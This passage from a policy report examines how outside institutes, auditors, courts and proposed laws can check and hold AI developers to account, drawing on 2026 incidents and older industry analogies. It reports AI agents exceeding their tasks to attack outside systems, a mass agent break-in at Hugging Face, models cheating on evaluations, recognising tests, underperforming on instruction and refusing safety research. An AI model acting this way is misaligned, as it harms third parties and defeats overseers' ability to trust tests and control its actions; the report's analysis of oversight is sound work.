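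CAISI's examination of ChatGPT Agent in 2025 shows the value of early access and longer testing. Early access helped its staff understand the system's design, and they later found two previously unknown security flaws. They initially thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, and would have passed the system if they had stopped there. With more work, they got past those protections about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

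Kimi K3 needed no such effort, because its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the cyberattack tasks in the joint test.

### Behaviour in tests and in use

OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra respects security boundaries better than GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI tested Astra in September 2026, before its public release, with OpenAI's filters against cyberattack switched off. But in a simulation, Astra went beyond its assignment and completed an attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

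Both findings may be right, since a model can behave better in ordinary work but worse under pressure. OpenAI's simulation used ordinary coding work, while UK AISI gave the models a difficult security task that tempted them to break the rules. Astra also often asked for permission, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its judgement, and it sometimes treated that as permission. When the institute rewrote the instructions to specify exactly what the model could touch, Astra still occasionally attacked something else.

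UK AISI's test found an important exception to OpenAI's general statement about better behaviour, one that the company's average across 54,000 tasks did not show. The test can't establish how often customers would see it, because the filters were off, the situation was artificial, and Astra may have detected that.

The institute had designed that test after the accident in its laboratory in July. The institute had been comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

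Ten runs in 122 doesn't establish an 8% rate for ordinary use. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by one agent. The runs also weren't independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going outside the task.

The rules were less clear than they should have been. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and some systems they had to leave alone, but UK AISI acknowledges that it gave no specific instruction about using the open internet. The accident showed that this behaviour is possible, but not how common it is.

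Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed cases. But two of the models often refused to do the research, which left fewer chances to see whether they would sabotage it.

UK AISI found that past incidents are a useful source of new tests, but it said that detecting failures that no earlier model has shown is an urgent and unsolved problem.

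### Company procedures

Institutes have published least about whether companies follow their own procedures. CAISI's official duties cover the abilities and security of AI systems and don't mention auditing a company's conduct. UK AISI could ask a company for its records, but under a voluntary arrangement the company chooses which ones to show.

Even complete records show only what someone wrote down. To check whether a developer ran a test before a release, an auditor can compare the test log with computing bills and release dates, then ask the engineer who ran it. Proving that a company did not do something is harder. OpenAI says it avoids training its models on their written reasoning, because that could teach them to hide their intentions. An auditor would have to examine the training system itself to confirm this, probably more than once.

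The EU AI Office has the legal power to demand documents, and evaluators working inside companies see more than either institute does. For now, they are more likely than the institutes to be able to check claims about a company's procedures.

### Models that recognise a test

A behaviour test loses much of its value if the model knows it is being tested. UK AISI reported in April that an open-source AI agent it had put in a sealed environment identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating the agent, despite the institute's initial precautions. According to OpenAI, Astra's safety report also lists test recognition as a limit on its behaviour results.

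Recognising a test can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. The model may behave well because it expects someone to be watching, or attack a company presented as real because it believes the company is fictional. UK AISI still could not tell to what extent the agents in its July accident had believed they were in a test.

A related weakness of ability tests is that a model might deliberately do badly. Campus Technology reported that Astra could underperform without detection when researchers told it to. This is not evidence that Astra does so without being told, but it weakens claims that a model lacks an ability because it scored poorly. Access to the model's internals would help, because researchers could retrain it or look for signs that it had recognised the test. They don't yet have a method that can settle whether a poor score was deliberate.

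### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR ran into a different problem when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is how many hours a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. OpenAI gave METR the finished model, its raw reasoning, and a version without safeguards.

Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to score the cheating, and METR (2026) published all three results:

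| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, though both come from the same model and the same runs. There is a case for each rule. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown it can do the task, but it might have been able to do it honestly. Excluding the runs with cheating avoids wrongly counting them as successes or failures, but it removes several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative. Skill at cheating is also relevant if the concern is what a model might do to reach its goal.

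METR considered none of the figures from its independent measurement reliable. It still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models, relying partly on the long-term trend and partly on test scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions based on private information, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions at the company's request.

Government institutes face the same problem. Every model UK AISI checked for cheating attempted it in some cyber tests, including Sol in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, so asking them didn't help much. UK AISI's staff therefore read the transcripts before publishing an ability score. An institute can also fix its methods in advance, as CAISI did with DeepSeek. When the choice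 of method changes the result, it can publish the alternatives, as METR did.

### Time and effort

Elicitation is the effort to get a model to do its best. If testers give a model too little computing power or poor tools, they may conclude that it lacks an ability that a determined attacker would find. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached UK AISI's computing limit, and the institute describes its Zero Energy results as the least the Astra models can do.

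Good elicitation and reading transcripts both take time. The American order of June 2026 allows a review of up to 30 days, which is long enough to run even the Zero Energy test, where GPT-6 Astra typically needed about 43 hours, but not to build it. An institute therefore needs hard tests ready before a model arrives, but Zero Energy was out of date almost as soon as UK AISI used it. UK AISI warns that faster releases could pressure outside testers to skip the checks that make their results trustworthy.

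### Rival developers as checkers

Rival developers have the skill, computers and recent experience with similar models to test a safety claim. They also have a motive that a friendly institute may lack, since they benefit commercially from faults in a competitor's model. If Anthropic tried hard to break an OpenAI safeguard and failed, that would be better evidence that the safeguard works than OpenAI's own failure to break it.

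When AI companies test each other's models, outsiders can't see how hard the testers tried. Two companies that test each other every year may learn to be lenient, because each knows its own model will be tested next. A company could also exaggerate a fault, or learn more than it should about a competitor's unreleased product. Its tests may also be unfair to another company's models, as some were in the 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic.

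These problems matter much less when a rival finds something that others can reproduce. If Google reports a jailbreak in Claude, UK AISI can try it the same afternoon, and Google's motives don't affect whether it works. Rivals would therefore be useful for finding faults, which an institute could then confirm, but they would be poor judges of whether a model is safe enough, because that judgment depends so much on effort and scoring.

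### Claims an institute can check now

UK AISI and CAISI can already show that a model has a dangerous ability or that a safeguard fails, and others have good reason to believe them. They can also catch a developer that overstates its results, as CAISI did with DeepSeek, and find counterexamples to a claim that a model behaves safely.

A government institute can't confirm that a model lacks an ability altogether. It can only report that the model failed specific tests on a given date, with a given amount of effort by the testers. That finding is still useful for deciding whether to release the model, provided someone repeats the tests when the model or the tools around it improve. Similarly, the institute can report how many hours a safeguard held up against expert attack.

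No institute can yet confirm that a model will behave in use as it did in tests, particularly if the failures are rare. For claims that a company followed a procedure, evidence exists that an experienced auditor would know how to assess, but UK AISI and CAISI have no right to see it.

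## Accountability for AI safety

Suppose an auditor sees a developer's records and finds that the company skipped a test it had promised to run. The auditor has verified that a claim was false, and accountability concerns whether the company must answer for it.

The Dutch scholar Mark Bovens set out a widely used definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He describes a relation between an actor and a forum, which is any person or body the actor must answer to, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament. The relation has three parts:

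- A duty to explain: the actor must explain and justify what it did.
- A body able to judge: the forum can ask questions and decide whether the answers are good enough.
- Consequences: the actor may suffer if the forum decides against it. The forum doesn't have to punish anyone, as long as it could.

A company can be transparent without being accountable. If it posts a 200-page safety report on its website, anyone may read it, but the company doesn't have to answer readers' questions. Verification isn't enough for accountability either. If an institute proves that a safeguard doesn't work, a judge would need that finding, but the company may still ignore it.

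### Four arrangements compared

| | Duty to explain | Ability to judge | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry pool, such as the Frontier Model Forum | Weak: members choose what to share | Mixed: expert, but the members judge one another | None published |
| Voluntary institute, such as UK AISI | Weak: lasts only while the company agrees | Strong on abilities and safeguards, weak on company procedures | Weak: bad publicity, if the institute can publish |
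| Regulator with powers, such as the EU AI Office | Strong: can demand documents and access | Mixed: wide access, but less research experience | Strong: fines and withdrawal from the market |
| Evaluators chosen by the company | Mixed: a contract can give wide access | Strong on whatever the company shows them | Weak: bad publicity, within the contract's limits |

The regulator scores best, but its score reflects what the law allows the AI Office to do more than what the office has done, because its enforcement powers began only in August 2026.

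Voluntary institutes and company-chosen evaluators get similar scores and differ mainly in whom they answer to. Members of Parliament can ask a minister why UK AISI missed something. A private evaluator answers to its own board and, under its contract, to the company it is examining.

### Who brought the Hugging Face break-in to light

The July attack and the reports about it came in this order, according to OpenAI's own technical report and press accounts:

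- **11 to 13 July:** Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announced this publicly.
- **26 August:** OpenAI published its technical report. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, published the results of an outside investigation.

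So the victim revealed the attack, five days before OpenAI said its agents were responsible. None of the four arrangements would obviously have revealed it sooner. Hugging Face doesn't belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and OpenAI could not warn the other members about something it hadn't noticed. UK AISI and CAISI test the models companies give them but don't watch the companies' own experiments. A regulator would have received a report only after OpenAI understood what had happened. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's monitoring systems might have spotted the agents, but OpenAI announced its first assessments of that kind in November.

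OpenAI made its discovery seven days after the attack ended and announced it one day later. A stricter duty to report would therefore have saved very little time in this case, but a duty to monitor experiments properly might have saved much more.

OpenAI said it had published its own report on the attack and commissioned an independent one, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). METR's investigators found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The public would know far less without this work. But OpenAI decided whether to invite outside investigators, and they had no power to order changes.

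A week after OpenAI's announcement, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents, covering the questions to ask, the access investigators might need and how to share the findings. Agreeing on these points before an incident would help, because a company is poorly placed to set fair terms for an investigation into itself.

### The Australian website and other late disclosures

Hugging Face noticed the break-in, but a less skilled victim might not have. ITPro reports that the July incident prompted a wave of admissions by AI companies, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that California's complaint against OpenAI also describes unauthorised access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information.

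A government whose health records are at risk needs an explanation quickly, because it has to secure its systems and may have to warn patients. It should ask the company for three dates:

1. When did the agents get in?
2. When did the company find out?
3. When did the company tell the government?

The time between the first two dates shows how well the company monitors its models, and the time between the last two shows how willing it is to admit a problem. The first delay is easier to excuse, because rare misbehaviour can be hard to find among millions of records, whereas a short warning takes little time to write.

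Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. The delays are counted from the incident itself, so they may reflect poor monitoring, reluctance to disclose, or both. The cases that outsiders found first are more worrying, because nobody knows how many others the outsiders missed.

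On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". That is a good rule, but OpenAI can change it. A foreign government may also struggle to check whether OpenAI follows it, because most of the records and engineers are in the United States.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. It was the first case a state had brought over the cyberattacks. His two main claims are that OpenAI broke consumer protection law by misleading people about how safely it tested its models, and that it created a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that interferes with the public's rights or safety.

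Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to test and develop its models safely. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he also wants financial penalties and any profits from the practices he calls risky. So far the court has imposed nothing, and the allegations have not gone to trial.

Bonta's office and OpenAI disagree about whether the company should have foreseen the July attack. The office calls it "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI has called the attack unprecedented and a "warning shot". The company's records should help settle this, because Bonta's case would be much stronger if staff had reported earlier escapes and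 managers had carried on with the same set-up.

A court can provide all three parts of accountability. It can make a company hand over evidence, decide whether the company broke the law, and order it to change its conduct or pay. But courts are slow and usually act after the damage is done, and a judge will need experts to explain how the models behaved.

Getting an explanation has already proved difficult. Bonta opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, later that month. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports his complaint that OpenAI sent mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta is right, even a subpoena didn't produce a prompt answer, so an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation should not expect one from a reluctant company.

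OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also broke into outside systems, though that doesn't excuse OpenAI. Bonta's office says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times. If a company's own count becomes central to a case against it, other companies may decide to track such incidents less carefully.

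### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with almost as much access as an employee. Anthropic and OpenAI both took on such evaluators in the autumn of 2026 but gave them quite different jobs.

| Evaluator and company | What it sees or examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-level access for six people, though Anthropic told staff not to discuss model architectures with them | Its findings, without Anthropic's approval but with some protected details left out |
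| SecureBio at Anthropic | The lowest of three levels of access | What Anthropic permits |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, some unreleased, with training data, flagged behaviour and records of interventions | Unfavourable findings, but not confidential evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in two assessments | OpenAI has promised public reporting |
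| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs late in training | Its findings, except results on internal-only models and other protected details |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training, to find faults and improve alignment | Its discoveries, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, which can also teach it to cheat. An evaluator who watches a large training run may catch the cheating before the company has a finished product to sell.

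Apollo has one of the most useful assignments for accountability. It will judge whether models could secretly work against their developers and, if so, whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Answering the second question means judging the company as well as its model. Goodfire's work is closer to joint research. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a partner that helps fix a model is poorly placed to judge it independently.

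An evaluator with access can ask follow-up questions, which a reader of a published report can't do. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report earlier in 2026, it saw a draft of the company's internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. Anthropic therefore gave a real explanation to a competent judge, but it did so by choice.

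The companies have said less about money. OpenAI generally compensates outside assessors with funding or subsidised computing power, according to Stan Ventures, a marketing firm that summarised the company's terms. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free computing power and access to models. Refusing fees removes one source of pressure, but METR still depends on the companies for access and could lose it by offending them.

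OpenAI can end its relationship with Apollo or Transluce by not arranging another project after their short pilots. Amodei promised that evaluators' access to Anthropic would be permanent, but no law obliges Anthropic to keep METR. An evaluator could also quit and say why, which would embarrass the company. That threat works better for a well-known evaluator with other income than for a small one that needs the contract.

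### Whether reporting duties discourage sharing

The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will share less with one another if sharing can require them to report to the government. If telling a rival about a near-miss brought in a regulator, a company might tell nobody. Other developers would miss the warning, and the regulator might not hear about the problem either.

The forum adds that vague rules lead companies to report different things, which makes their reports hard to compare. It also warns against deadlines that assume a company already knows the cause of an accident. A regulator could instead ask for a brief notice within days and a full analysis later.

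The main objection is that a confidential channel can shelter misconduct. If a member's AI agents broke into a hospital's computer systems, the company could tell only the other five members, under terms that forbid them to pass it on. The hospital wouldn't know about the break-in, yet the company could say that it had shared the incident responsibly.

Lawmakers can meet both concerns by basing the duty to report on what happened. A company that lost control of an agent would have to report it whether or not it had told its rivals, and telling its rivals about a near-miss would not create a new duty to report. The forum should be able to accept this, since it wants formal reports of clearly defined serious events.

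Without penalties, a company can save money by hiding an accident. Suppose that admitting the accident would cost the company $20 million in business, and that outsiders have a 50% chance of discovering it anyway. Silence then costs $10 million on average, so a company that cares only about money keeps quiet. Now add a fine, charged on discovery, of $1 million for each day the company hid the accident, and suppose that discovery takes 100 days. The average cost of silence rises to $60 million, three times the cost of admitting the accident. Silence would save money only if the chance of discovery were below about 17%.

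The harder task is deciding which events count. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

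The Hugging Face attack looks like a loss of control. The Gemini break-ins are less clear, because Google says its safety checks worked as intended and might argue that it never lost control of the model. The bill's list of definitions doesn't include "loss of control", so a regulator would need to define it. The forum wants the companies that must report to help write such definitions. These companies know the technology best, but they also have an interest in definitions that exclude their own accidents.

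### Capture and political pressure

Regulatory capture occurs when an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because they can shape it to their benefit. Ferguson's complaint about "moat-digging" is a modern version of this argument.

AI companies could capture a government AI institute without bribing anyone. The institute hires from the companies and depends on them for models, and its staff may hope to work for them later. Staff may also come to see risks as the companies do, because the companies supply much of their information. This pressure can affect even a respected private evaluator. METR left some unflattering claims out of a report to preserve working relationships.

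UK AISI published its finding about Astra's simulated attacks on outside software, and an account of its own accident. This is some evidence against capture, because it shows that the institute can publish reports that embarrass a company or itself, although readers can't tell from them what it decided to leave out.

Pressure from politicians needs different protection. Rules on funding and on staff moving between an institute and the companies can limit the companies' influence, but they would not have stopped the Trump administration from blocking CAISI's publications. Protecting an institute only from the companies could leave it exposed to pressure from a minister, who may be friendly with them.

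Private evaluators need oversight too. The developers chose Irregular and decided when to disclose most of the breaches during its tests. A licensing body could require a tester to report a fault in its set-up directly, without waiting for its customers.

### The White House Accord and Illinois's audits

President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of control:

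1. The company monitors its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes faults.
3. An outside auditor assesses both.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reads the audits and makes managers fix what is wrong.

An auditor under this accord should get a good explanation, and the board committee has real power over managers. But the committee belongs to the company, and outsiders have no formal way to enforce the promises. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

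Existing law may make the promises partly enforceable. Ferguson's FTC is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects the agency to compel executives to testify. A company that advertises an independent audit and then ignores it could face a claim that it deceived the public. California makes a similar argument about OpenAI's promises in its suit. But companies may respond by promising less or by making their promises vaguer.

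Illinois's SB 315 legally requires the developers it covers to undergo outside audits, which companies that signed the accord have only promised to do. The law applies whether or not a developer signed the accord. Because skipping a required audit is illegal, the state has a basis for acting before an accident, whereas California had to build its case on one.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would create national audits. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026, after splitting their draft Great American AI Act into 11 bills, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes two kinds of outside check, which assess different things.

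| | Accord auditor | FRONTIER Act compliance auditor | FRONTIER Act licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do the company's controls work? | Does the company follow its published safety framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
| Companies covered | Six signatories | Large frontier developers | Very large frontier developers |
| Who hires the checker | The company | The company | The company, from a list of licensed organisations |
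| Outside consequences | None in the accord | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Up to $1 million per violation per day, and possible referral for an emergency order |

A compliance audit can catch a company that skips its promised tests, but it can't do much if the promised tests are weak. The bill would set minimum requirements for the promises, and the licensed verifier would judge whether the protection is adequate, which the bill defines as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk. A technical firm can estimate how often a filter fails, but whether faster medical research justifies some chance of 50 deaths is a political judgement, and the bill would leave much of it to a private organisation.

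The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let each developer choose its own verifier, so the bill keeps a weakness of company-chosen evaluators. However, a verifier would have to prove its independence from the AI industry and report its sources of income. It could also lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to make the recommended repairs. This rule gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems in writing.

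Verifiers will still find it hard to stay independent with so few customers. If a verifier earns all its income equally from five developers, annoying one puts a fifth of that income at risk. Having the government assign verifiers would weaken that pressure. The bill instead asks Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, to report every year on the verifiers' independence.

The bill would have much stronger consequences than the accord. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court. The government would have to give its reasons in writing. Written reasons would have made its dispute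 with Anthropic over Fable much easier to judge if that order had been issued under this law.

Fines for breaking an emergency order could reach $10 million a day. The ordinary limit is $1 million, which looks modest beside the companies' spending, since a developer counts as very large only if it spends at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $9 million a day. Several violations at once would cost more, but a developer might be able to afford a single one.

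The bill also has gaps in who it covers. A developer would need a licensed verifier only if it exceeded both a spending threshold and a revenue threshold, so one that spent $20 billion on a dangerous model but sold very little would be exempt. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if better methods made dangerous models cheaper to train. And the commerce secretary would appoint the official who licenses verifiers, which leaves the system open to the political pressure that has troubled CAISI.

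The July version of the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The country would gain national audits and emergency powers, but if the national rules proved weak, states could not add stricter ones.

The bill has made little progress. In August, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face attack and have a committee take up the bill in September. Obernolte later hoped for a hearing in November. Lau and colleagues reported that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict, so Illinois could keep its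 audits if they matched or exceeded the national ones. It would also widen incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help to build their successors.

The current bill lapses in January unless Congress passes it first. Frank Pallone, a Democrat, is then in line to chair the House committee that handles it, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026). A Democratic House could pass Trahan's stricter version, but Trump would still have to sign it, and his administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation in favour of what he calls "tremendous self-policing".

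## Industry bodies under public supervision

Other industries have long policed themselves, sometimes well. In the better cases, companies pay for and staff a shared safety body, and a public authority with its own powers supervises it. Hassabis proposed this arrangement for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are now trying to build the private half of it. Nuclear power, aviation, cars and securities have all tried similar arrangements, with very different results.

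### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread the situation, and part of the reactor core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators recognised the problem in time, but nobody clearly warned the Pennsylvania plant. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, told the industry to set its own standards of excellence and check that plants met them. By December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

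INPO inspects plants in four steps:

1. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other utilities visits a plant and watches how its staff work.
2. The team tells the plant's managers and the utility's chief executive what they need to fix, in a confidential report.
3. INPO grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5.
4. At an annual meeting, the chief executives of all the utilities see one another's grades.

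The classic study of this system is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident anywhere would turn the public against all of them. A chief executive with a bad grade therefore faced a room full of people whose plants he was endangering. The grades also affect insurance costs, because the utilities insure their plants through a mutual company that requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

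Peer pressure didn't always work. INPO privately criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for several years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's safety regulator, learned that operators were sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's chairman and president soon left. The owner responded only after a regulator with the power to close the plant intervened.

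American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 88% in 2000, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. Plants that seldom break down are usually well run, so these figures are encouraging, but they don't show how much INPO contributed. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and owners made more money by keeping their reactors running. All the utilities joined INPO at once, so there are no non-members to compare them with.

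Both INPO and the NRC can miss a serious danger. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that years of corrosion from leaking acid had made a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

The public also sees very little of INPO's work. INPO gave the NRC some of its reports on condition that they stayed confidential. A group linked to Public Citizen sued for them and lost in 1992. The court's ruling in that case, on voluntary submissions, also matters for the material developers give CAISI.

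Unlike AI companies, nuclear utilities sold electricity in separate regions, so a utility that taught its neighbour to run a reactor safely lost no customers. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, another presidential commission recommended in 2011 that the oil industry set up a body like INPO, but warned that oil companies compete and have proprietary technology to protect. The commission also wanted the new body kept apart from the industry's main lobbying group, but the industry set up a safety centre within that group.

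### Protected reports in aviation

OpenAI's Chris Lehane prefers to compare AI with aviation. He pointed out that airlines and aircraft makers have worked together on safety for decades while competing for business (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain six weeks earlier because of the same confusion about when to descend. United had warned its own pilots but not TWA's.

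The Federal Aviation Administration set up a confidential reporting system. Pilots were reluctant at first to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The system has since received well over a million reports.

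A pilot who reports a near-miss gives up a little privacy but avoids punishment, while an AI company that reports one might gain nothing and frighten its investors. Limited protection from penalties could help, particularly if it covered the engineers who report as well as their employers.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, founded in the late 1990s, uses information like this to fix safety problems. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies study accidents together, choose fixes and commit to making them. To decide which fixes are worth the money, analysts review past crashes and estimate how likely each fix would have been to prevent them.

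The FAA says the fatality risk of American commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Fatality risk usually means the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight will die. To calculate it, analysts usually add up the fraction of people aboard who died in each crash and divide the total by the number of flights.

The risk certainly fell a lot, but the 83% figure is less certain. Fatal crashes were already so rare that one more or one fewer would change it noticeably. No passenger died in a crash of a scheduled American airline flight in 2007 or 2008, but a crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in February 2009. The FAA also credits new aircraft and regulations with part of the improvement, so the figure doesn't measure the team's own contribution. The longer record is still impressive, since American airlines went almost 16 years after Buffalo without another major crash.

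That run ended in January 2025, when an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then counted 15,214 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner there had come within a nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. The government already had the data but had not acted on it. A large collection of incident reports is useful only if somebody has the job of searching it and the authority to make changes.

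### Boeing's own inspectors

The FAA also shares work with the industry in a riskier way. It doesn't have the staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets the manufacturer's employees approve some of the design on its behalf. It used to appoint many of these employees individually, and they reported to FAA engineers. Under rules the FAA adopted in 2005, Boeing chose them and its managers supervised them.

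Boeing used this system to certify the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. False readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The investigation by the House of Representatives' transportation committee, published in September 2020, described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated by mistake, a delay he considered catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about the result and didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 survey of these representatives, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. The FAA had about 45 people overseeing a Boeing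 organisation of about 1,500. Some key FAA officials didn't know that Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful late in the design process.

The FAA had the legal power to stop the 737 MAX but didn't know enough to use it. A regulator that hands too much checking to a company eventually can no longer tell whether the company is doing it properly. In December 2020, Congress gave the FAA a say in who represents the agency at Boeing and made it illegal to interfere with those representatives.

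### How carmakers' cooperation slowed research

In the 1950s, when Los Angeles had severe smog, American carmakers agreed to research cleaner cars together and license the resulting patents to one another without charge. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors, alleging that they had used the agreement to hold the research back.

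According to the department, the companies had agreed to announce pollution controls together and install them only on dates they set jointly. It said they could have fitted a device to control crankcase fumes nationwide in their 1962 models but agreed to wait until 1963. It also said they agreed to tell California they couldn't control exhaust fumes before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four exhaust devices from companies outside the association, and the carmakers then found they could meet the requirement a year earlier.

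The companies settled the case before trial with a consent decree in 1969. They admitted nothing but accepted a ban on agreeing to delay pollution controls and on exchanging confidential information about them. They also had to license their existing patents free to anyone who wanted them.

California's law helps explain why a pool might want to go slowly. The state required a device on new cars only after approving two that worked, so a company that proved a device worked would help force an expense on the whole industry.

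Sharing patents could make this worse. Suppose that installing the device would cost each of four carmakers $50 million, and that the inventor could earn $80 million by licensing it. A company working alone would gain $30 million by inventing it. If the companies have promised to share their patents for free, the inventor earns nothing from licensing and loses $50 million, so all four have a reason to continue the research without producing a device.

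The same could happen with AI safety research. FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard is based on safeguards that developers already use. If a regulator adopted such a rule, each developer's improvement would raise the requirement for all of them, so companies in a pool might quietly agree not to improve too fast. But AI developers have more reason to break such an agreement than carmakers did in the 1950s, because AI customers sometimes pay for safer products, while drivers then rarely paid for cleaner exhausts.

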